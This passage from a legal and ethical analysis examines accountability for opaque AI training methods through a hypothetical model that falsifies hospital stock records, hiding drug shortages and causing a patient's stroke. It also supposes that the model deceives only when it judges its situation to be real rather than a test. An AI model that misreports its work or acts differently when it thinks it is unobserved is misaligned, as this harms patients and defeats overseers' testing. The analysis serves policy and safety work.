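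In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases that right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People have to deal with powerful institutions that they can't easily leave, such as employers and welfare offices, and to protect their interests they need to know which rules the institution follows and how it applied them. An obvious objection is that an institution that must explain everything may have to use a worse system, and so serve everybody worse. Vredenburgh thinks that loss is tolerable. Her argument seems more persuasive for someone refused a benefit than for the stroke patient, who had no decision to appeal. An explanation of the training would not have helped the patient deal with the hospital, but knowing that the hospital relied on a model nobody understood might have, since she could have asked a nurse to check her doses.

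In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community. He thinks power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can establish that those who hold it have the authority to use it and are using it properly. They can't do this, he argues, unless the powerful can explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them. This account fits a safeguard better than one that requires someone to have received an adverse decision.

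One could object that citizens can judge whether power is legitimate without knowing how its tools work. They can check that officials followed the law, tested the system and would lose their jobs for lying about it. Whether Tolland governs anyone by selling stockroom software is also debatable. A company more plausibly governs people when its training shapes what hundreds of millions of them hear from its model.

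In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) argues that the people who develop and use AI owe reasons to those it affects. Like Kiener, he treats responsibility as answering to others. One of his examples is an airline that can't properly explain to a grieving family why an automated system kept pushing the plane's nose down. In his view, the developer should understand its system well enough to tell the family what they want and need to know. He doesn't ask for a complete causal account, since people seldom give one another that, and he thinks we should probably not expect more from AI developers than from anyone else.

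Coeckelbergh doesn't say how much an explanation is worth, which is a problem for his argument. A family might choose a safer plane that nobody can explain over a more dangerous one that an engineer can explain. He suggests asking the people affected what kind of explanation they need, but they might say they would rather have the safer plane.

None of these arguments rules out every use of an opaque safeguard. Lazar's gives the best reason for public authorisation, because it treats the explanation as something citizens need in order to supervise the powerful. On that view, Tolland should at least tell the public which parts of its safety work nobody can explain.

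### Deferring to experts

Hardly anyone who accepts a vaccine could explain how it works, and people who live near a nuclear reactor rely on engineers they have never met. If they can reasonably accept these things, perhaps they can reasonably accept Tolland's training too.

The usual reply is that when people trust experts, the chain of trust normally reaches someone who understands. A parent trusts her doctor, and the doctor trusts a committee that includes immunologists. Those immunologists can explain why the vaccine works and who should not have it, and rival immunologists can tell them if they are wrong. With Tolland's model, the hospital trusts the managers, the managers trust the engineers, and the engineers trust a procedure that AI agents produced and no human understands.

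This reply overstates how much experts understand. Edward Jenner began vaccinating people against smallpox in 1796, about a century before scientists discovered viruses. Psychiatrists have no settled theory of how lithium works, so a patient who asks why she should trust it will eventually hear about trials. Much of people's trust in experts rests on tested reliability, and Tolland could fairly ask to be trusted on the same basis.

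However, the people who vouch for lithium understand the evidence for it and the limits of that evidence, even though they don't understand how it works. A statistician can explain why a trial compared similar groups of patients. Psychiatrists know that too much lithium is poisonous and that they need to measure its level in the blood.

The public can reasonably defer to people like these if outsiders can question them. Tolland's engineers can explain how they ran the tests, but not why passing them would make the model honest in a pharmacy. A trial in 100 hospitals would give them an answer for pharmacies. Requiring an expert who understands the mechanism would therefore be too strict, but the public does need a person who can explain why the evidence covers the proposed use. Nobody could do that if AI agents also designed the trial and interpreted its results in a way that no person could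 follow.

### What people say they want

Researchers have asked ordinary people how they would weigh explanation against accuracy in individual decisions, though not in safeguards. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain.

In the first study, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a person. In representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, the average rating was about 3.7 in both. People cared more about explanations when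 the stakes were high or the AI was distributing something scarce.

The researchers then had participants choose on a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, the average answer leaned towards accuracy. High stakes moved it further in that direction, but the effect was tiny, and high stakes had also made people value explanations more when they didn't have to give up accuracy to get them. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have biased the answers by telling participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes.

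A slider gives people little chance to think. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, whom the organisers chose to resemble the population of England, and each spent five days hearing experts and debating. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 members were uncomfortable with the idea of leaving more decisions entirely to machines. They then voted on which of three systems people should use in four situations:

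| Situation | Below human accuracy, full explanation | Human accuracy, partial explanation | Above human accuracy, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors argued that an accurate decision saves lives and that an explanation is little use if the diagnosis is wrong. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won, not the order in which the balls came out. In the other cases, jurors wanted explanations so that people could learn from a decision and do better next time, and so that humans could find and correct bias. The two juries mostly agreed, except on recruitment, where 14 of 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle system and those in Manchester split evenly among the three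 systems.

Tolland could cite both studies in its defence, especially as its model failed in a hospital. But the researchers told participants how accurate each system was. Van der Veer and colleagues chose accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and those levels may not match real systems. With an opaque safeguard, people would have to choose without knowing how accurate it is outside the tests. The survey also defined an explainable decision as one that someone can explain in non-technical terms, so some participants may have assumed that experts would understand the system even if they themselves did not.

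A better study would ask jurors to choose between two safeguards. One passes 95% of its tests, and engineers can explain where it is likely to fail. The other passes 99%, but nobody can explain where it is likely to fail. Jurors who chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes might well hesitate over this choice, because the explanation would help them judge how accurate the safeguard really is.

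Even a large majority in such a study would not amount to consent, because it would show only what most people would accept if asked. Five of the 36 jurors, for example, would not have chosen the most accurate system for strokes. Legislators could use the result as evidence, but they would still have to make the decision and answer for it.

### Making authorisation more than a formality

The encyclopedia's entry on consent suggests stricter requirements when an intervention is riskier, has more impact, is more controversial, or comes from someone with a conflict of interest and little supervision. On this basis, a model that recommends films would need no public approval, while a model that controls a hospital's drug stocks, sold for profit by a company that judged its own evidence, would need a good deal.

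Suppose a health regulator has to decide whether hospitals may use Tolland's model. It would need plain answers to the following questions, and so would the public:

- What can no human explain about the training, and how hard did the company try to find out?
- Which uses did the tests cover, and which did they leave out?
- What could hospitals use instead, and how well does it work?
- Who is at risk, including people who never use the model, and who profits?
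- How would anyone notice a failure?

The last question might have prevented the stroke, because the only honest answer was that a pharmacist would have to keep counting the boxes.

Publishing the answers doesn't ensure that anybody understands them, so the regulator could put them to a citizens' jury and ask the members to explain the risk in their own words before they vote. At the rates in the British study, fees and expenses for 36 jurors would come to £18,900, excluding organisers and experts. But a jury can only advise, so the regulator must have the power to refuse.

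The regulator should have the power to refuse a model before its release, while refusing is still easy. Where an undetected failure could injure someone, the simplest rule is to keep the model out of use until the regulator approves it. The regulator also needs to be able to give limited approval, such as for a trial in 100 hospitals, or for answering staff questions but not editing records. Bioethicists are usually suspicious when patients consent in advance to whatever their doctors decide, and a general permission to sell opaque models would be the same kind of consent from the whole public.

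A regulator that can refuse alignment methods will sometimes refuse one that would have saved lives. Drug regulators make the same mistake, and most countries accept it to keep dangerous drugs off the market. Approving a trial instead of refusing outright reduces the harm, because a good method still reaches everyone eventually.

Finally, the public should be able to withdraw its consent, as patients generally can even after treatment has begun. An approval for Tolland's model could expire after a year, or as soon as the company applies the method to a more capable model. But withdrawal is possible only if the hospital can manage without the model. If it has dismissed the staff who used to order the drugs and nobody remembers how to run the stockroom, the regulator will renew the approval whatever the evidence shows. The first approval should therefore require the hospital to regularly run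 its pharmacy for a few days with the model switched off.

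## Liability and penalties when no one can explain the failure

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$812 to Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Nobody had to explain why the chatbot got the fares wrong. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) attributes Moffatt's success to the fact that his loss was discrete, he was easy to identify, and there was one clear cause and a competent tribunal.

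The stroke patient meets most of these conditions, but her injury has several causes, and Tolland can blame the hospital. Suppose her care and lost earnings will cost $2 million. Whether she recovers the money depends heavily on which branch of law she sues under.

### What reasonable care required

To win in negligence, the patient must show that Tolland failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her stroke. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

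*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss.

Nobody can supply *P* for an opaque method, but a court can use the formula to work out how small *P* would have to be before the precaution stopped being worthwhile. If a simulated pharmacy would have cost Tolland $50,000, the break-even probability for one $2 million injury is 2.5%. If 500 hospitals use the model, it falls to about one in 20,000 for each hospital. Tolland's 3,000 passes could not show that the risk was that low, so skipping the simulation looks careless. A court can reach that conclusion without a theory of the training.

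Tolland may reply that no other developer tests its models in pharmacies. That helps, but it doesn't decide the matter, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most of the industry did not supply them.

The patient must then show that the simulation would have caught the fault. An expert can test this by running the model repeatedly in a copy of the pharmacy with a delivery missing. If the model hides the shortage in 40 of 100 runs, almost any competent test would have exposed it. If it does so once in 5,000 runs, Tolland can plausibly say that a reasonable test would have missed it.

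The claimant would find it harder to argue that Tolland was careless to use the method at all. She would have to show that a method people understood would have done better, and Tolland's test scores suggest the opposite. Her negligence claim is strongest against the decisions surrounding the method, such as the missing tests and the unrestricted sale.

Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by who had no idea how it happened. The English court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. That inference relies on common knowledge about barrels. Nobody knows how often a carefully trained model would hide a shortage, so the inference is of little use to the patient.

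Tolland will also blame the hospital. Medsker and Virmani describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Tolland could say something similar about a hospital that let a model edit its stock records and stopped counting the boxes, and in a negligence claim this might reduce what Tolland pays.

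The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had led to what its AI system did. If the patient proved that Tolland had skipped a test it owed her, Tolland would have had to show that skipping it made no difference. According to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, which left such claims to national law.

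The idea has since returned. In October 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview by Jahangir (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are split. A Green member who favours such rules said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

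### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, the patient would not have to show carelessness. American law imposes it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock. Few people engage in these activities, and they create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous.

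Stockroom software is hard to fit into that category. The test also depends on how much risk remains after reasonable care, which nobody knows for an opaque method. Neither the patient nor Tolland can show how large that risk was, and the patient bears the burden of proof. She has better prospects in product liability, where the question is whether the product was unsafe.

### The European directive

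The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products that companies first supply after 8 December 2026, so we assume Tolland released its model after that date. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

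Software now counts as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services, and that the law treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Bare source code is not a product, so Tolland could publish the code of its training procedure without becoming liable for it, but it is liable for the model the procedure produced.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, or the loss of property or data that they do not use purely for work. The patient can therefore claim for her stroke, but the hospital can't recover the cost of repairing its records.

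#### What makes the model defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient will argue that anyone is entitled to expect stock software not to report stock that doesn't exist. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it. If the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This last factor applies more clearly to a safety filter, sold to stop harmful behaviour by other models, than to Tolland's general-purpose model.

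A label warning that nobody understands the training would give Tolland only limited protection. The warning is part of the product's presentation, so it affects what people are entitled to expect. But no contract can limit liability towards the injured person, and this patient never saw the contract. Tolland also cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the pharmacist, because the directive rules out a reduction where a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. It would have to pay her and then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

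#### Evidence and presumptions

Once the patient has made her claim plausible, a court must order Tolland to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. Under the directive's preamble (Council of the EU, 2024), this includes documents Tolland has to create by compiling what it has. The court can also require Tolland to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Tolland must therefore hand over its test results, the agents' logs and the record of who approved the release, but not an explanation of the training, because it has none.

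A court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose evidence. Tolland's ignorance does not trigger that presumption, but hiding a memo about its ignorance would.

She has two other routes. First, a court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, and she can argue that a stock system that makes up its figures is a similar case. Tolland will say that a language model, unlike a bottle, has thousands of uses, and that hardly anybody expects it never to be wrong. That reply is weaker for a falsification that looks deliberate than for an arithmetic mistake.

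If the court isn't convinced, she can rely on technical complexity. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult for her and she shows that they are likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and says that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. The 40 falsifications in 100 reruns would be good evidence that a defect is likely. Doctors can testify about whether the missed doses caused the stroke.

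Tolland may rebut any of these presumptions, but it can only point to its tests again, because no one understands how its method works. A developer that understood its training might be able to show that the training could not have produced this behaviour, and that a fault in the hospital's database was a better explanation.

The preamble justifies the easier standard of proof partly on the grounds that manufacturers have more expertise and information than the people they injure. Tolland could object that this reason does not apply to it, because it knows no more than the patient about the crucial point. But the rule has no exception for an equally ignorant company, and it would be odd to reward Tolland for selling something it could not explain.

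### If nobody could have discovered the defect

Tolland's best remaining argument is the state-of-knowledge defence, also called the development risk defence. A company is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, either when it released the product or while the product was under its control. According to the preamble, the standard is the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew.

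The defect is the model's tendency to hide shortages, not the training that caused it. Someone who knew nothing about the training could have found that tendency by testing the model in a simulated pharmacy. The company would argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure because nobody understood the training, but this defence should fail if the reruns expose the tendency easily.

An English court went further under the 1985 rules in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), where patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before Britain began screening donated blood for the virus. The judge rejected the defence because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection, even if nobody could tell which bags. AI developers know that models sometimes deceive people, so a court that followed this reasoning might hold Tolland liable even for a flaw that no test of its model could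 have found. But English decisions do not bind courts in the EU, and another court could find that general knowledge too vague to count as knowledge of this defect.

Opacity strengthens the defence when no available test could reveal the flaw. Suppose the model hides shortages only when it classifies its situation as real with high confidence, and no available simulation is realistic enough to be classified that way. An expert who understood the training method might have predicted this behaviour from how the training assigned rewards, which would have made the defect discoverable. No expert could have done so if nobody understands the method. A developer's own ignorance therefore doesn't help its defence, but it may benefit if everyone else is ignorant too. This gives it a reason not to fund research into its method, because a breakthrough could make its defects discoverable.

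The directive limits this advantage. A manufacturer has control of its software for as long as it can supply updates, so discoveries made in that time count against it. If, five months after the release, another laboratory publishes a way to expose the flaw, Tolland can't rely on what people knew at the release to excuse a stroke in the eighth month.

Member states may also remove the defence, either by keeping existing rules or by introducing new ones for particular categories of product, if the new rules are proportionate and justified by the public interest. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A country could try to exclude it for models whose developers can't explain their safeguards. Developers could then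 still use opaque methods, but they would have to pay for harm they didn't foresee.

Courts have not yet faced the question of whether a result counts as accessible knowledge when AI agents recorded it in logs that no person read or could have followed. Tolland's agents might have logged a result that revealed the flaw. If that result counts as accessible knowledge, the defence fails. If knowledge must be understandable to humans, a developer is better protected from liability the less its staff can follow their own agents. The first reading fits the purpose of the directive better, at least where Tolland could have had another AI system search the logs for warnings.

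### Where the directive applies

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were going to be late. At least four had adopted laws by early December. Hungary did so in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith, and Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but this count includes Lithuania because Reed Smith gives the number and date of its act.

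According to Rijksoverheid's *Meer bescherming en rechtszekerheid bij schade door gebrekkige producten* (2026), the Dutch government sent a bill to parliament in February, and the bill takes effect only after both chambers approve it. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

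A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. A patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to sue Tolland under existing national law. The courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. If her claim failed, she might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

The German act also lets a court order people outside the case to disclose evidence, so the patient could obtain the hospital's stock logs even if she sued only Tolland. The court can appoint an expert to examine source code or training data for trade secrets before her side sees them. This review, like the procedure for trade secrets under the GDPR, helps little when no expert can explain the code.

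Britain has left the EU but still uses rules based on the 1985 law. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. It does not expect to report until late 2027.

### AI models as products in American courts

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The best-known decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. A mother sued the company behind a chatbot app that her 14-year-old son had been using before he killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

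The ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests how the stroke patient could frame her case. A false entry in a stock record looks much more like a malfunction than the expression of an idea. Courts have also examined the design of other software. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) mentions a recent ruling against Meta and YouTube for building addictive platforms that harmed a young user's mental health.

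Many states require someone who sues over a product's design to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger. This is a serious obstacle when the method is opaque, because the patient can't say how Tolland should have changed the training if its own engineers don't know. But the alternative doesn't have to involve the training. She can propose a version of the product that can suggest changes to the stock records but not make them, and any software engineer could testify that Tolland was able to build it.

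### When the harm is larger than the company

All these rules assume that the company can pay. Tolland can afford $2 million. Suppose instead that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing a trillion dollars' worth of harm, and that its developer is worth $100 billion. If *p* is the probability, *L* the loss and *A* the company's assets, then

expected harm to society = *p* × *L* = $100 million

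expected cost to the company = *p* × min(*L*, *A*) = $10 million

The company can lose no more than it owns, so the other $90 million in expected losses falls on victims and taxpayers. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A $50 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth the money to society, but it would save the company only $10 million, so the company has too little financial reason to buy it. These figures are invented, and with an opaque method nobody could estimate the probability of failure, assumed here to be one in 10,000.

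A compensation fund would help the victims of a bankrupt company. The directive lets countries use or create such funds, preferably without public money. At a German parliamentary hearing described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the federation of consumer organisations suggested that a fund modelled on the one that protects package holidaymakers could be set up later if cases showed the need. According to A&O Shearman, the Bundestag later asked the government to study a privately funded scheme. Such a fund could pay the stroke patient if Tolland collapsed, but it probably could not pay out a trillion dollars. If every developer paid the same contribution, the fund would not make any of them more careful.

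#### Insurance

Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance for harm beyond what they could pay for themselves. An insurer would then have reason to inspect the company, charge more for risky practices and refuse to cover the worst of them. For example, it might charge Tolland less if the model could not edit records, or refuse to cover the model's use in pharmacies until somebody had run a trial in one. Percy and d'Avila Garcez count insurers, along with investors and creditors, among the market actors that can hold AI companies to account.

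Insurers set prices from past losses, and a new opaque method has none. They also rely on few customers having accidents at the same time, whereas one hidden flaw could affect 500 hospitals at once. They would probably respond with a high premium, a low coverage limit or an exclusion. A high premium could be useful, since it would push developers towards methods they can explain. But no insurance company has a trillion dollars to pay for a catastrophe. Nuclear power has the same difficulty. American reactor operators combine private insurance with a shared pool that they all pay into after a serious accident, and the law caps their total liability.

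#### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, while it still can. If a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would let the court add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. Courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so this would be a considerable change.

In the example, the company needs to face another $90 million in expected cost. If a relevant near miss has a 1% chance of happening, an award of $9 billion would add that amount. A less likely near miss requires a larger award, and if the chance is below about one in 1,100, even an award that took the company's entire $100 billion would be too small. The plan also gives no protection against a disaster that comes without warning.

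American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful. If the compensation for a stroke is $2 million, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $18 million, one five-hundredth of the award in the example. Legislation might help, but it can't override this limit. Most countries in continental Europe do not award punitive damages.

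Opacity causes a deeper problem for Weil's proposal than for any of the others, because the court has to decide whether the small harm came from the same weakness that could cause the large one. The stroke might mean that Tolland's training makes models deceive people whenever telling the truth looks disadvantageous, in which case a more capable model could do immense damage. The problem might also be limited to stock records. A court can order compensation for the stroke without knowing which is true, but it can't sensibly set an award for the avoided catastrophe. It could presume the worse possibility and let Tolland rebut it, as the directive does with defects. That would put strong pressure on developers to understand their methods, but it would sometimes impose billions in damages for a quirk.

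### Fines

Regulators can impose penalties even when no one has been injured, and they usually don't have to prove what caused an accident. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently breaking a rule, for instance by giving the AI Office misleading information or refusing it access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

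California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. They apply if a large developer fails to publish required documents, fails to report a serious incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own safety framework. A $1 million penalty is 0.001% of the value of a $100 billion company, so it matters mainly for the publicity unless there are many violations.

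Regulators can fine a company for conduct they can establish from documents, so fines work as well for opaque methods as for others. For the same reason, fines may miss the actual fault, since Tolland could obey every disclosure rule and still sell the model that caused the stroke. If regulators do fine Tolland, the patient gets none of the money.

### Answering to a parliament

In October 2026 OpenAI had to answer questions at an Australian parliamentary hearing about its breach of a government portal. Such a hearing is closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than a fine is, because members of parliament can ask follow-up questions in public and judge the answers. They are also a natural forum for this breach because they oversee the government and represent the people who use its portal.

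At a hearing of this kind, a company can say what the system did, when the company noticed, whom it told and who had allowed the system to act. If members ask whether the failure could happen again, a company that relies on a safeguard no one understands can describe the new restrictions on its systems, but it can't say it has corrected the cause.

Parliamentary hearings are weakest at imposing consequences. A parliament can change the law or press the government to stop buying from a company, but it has limited power over executives and computers in another country. Percy and d'Avila Garcez are pessimistic about hearings in general, and think political oversight and independent board members do not seem to work for disruptive AI. They may be too pessimistic about a hearing that a regulator or a large customer follows closely, since Bovens's standard is met if somebody else can act on its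 findings.

### Whether payment or an apology is enough

The patient may want compensation, acknowledgment and an explanation from Tolland, but the law is good at providing only compensation. The money pays for her care and is also a rough public statement that the loss should not be hers, which she may reasonably care about more than how the failure happened. But under strict liability Tolland can pay without discussing its conduct, and if it settles out of court, it will often insist on confidentiality and admit nothing. A law that makes it easier for her to be paid may therefore leave her knowing less about what happened.

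She may also want reasons, which Kiener thinks Tolland owes her even if it was not at fault. A payment doesn't provide them, but a trial sometimes does, because her lawyer can question the managers under oath about why nobody tested a pharmacy. It would be better if any settlement over an AI system's failure included a written account of what the company knew and did, with a copy for the regulator.

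Percy and d'Avila Garcez recall that Meta's chief executive apologised at a congressional hearing to parents whose children had taken their own lives under the influence of social media. They consider the underlying problem more urgent now than it was then. An apology can be worth little, but it means more if the speaker says what he did wrong and commits to changing it.

Tolland can meet the first of these conditions by truthfully apologising for selling hospitals a model it had never tried in one, and for not telling them that nobody understood the training. The second is harder to meet, and it matters to the third thing she may want, which is that nobody else gets hurt. Tolland can promise to take the model out of stockrooms, but it can't promise that the training won't fail in the same way elsewhere. She would be right not to accept such a promise until someone can explain the method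 or Tolland stops using it.
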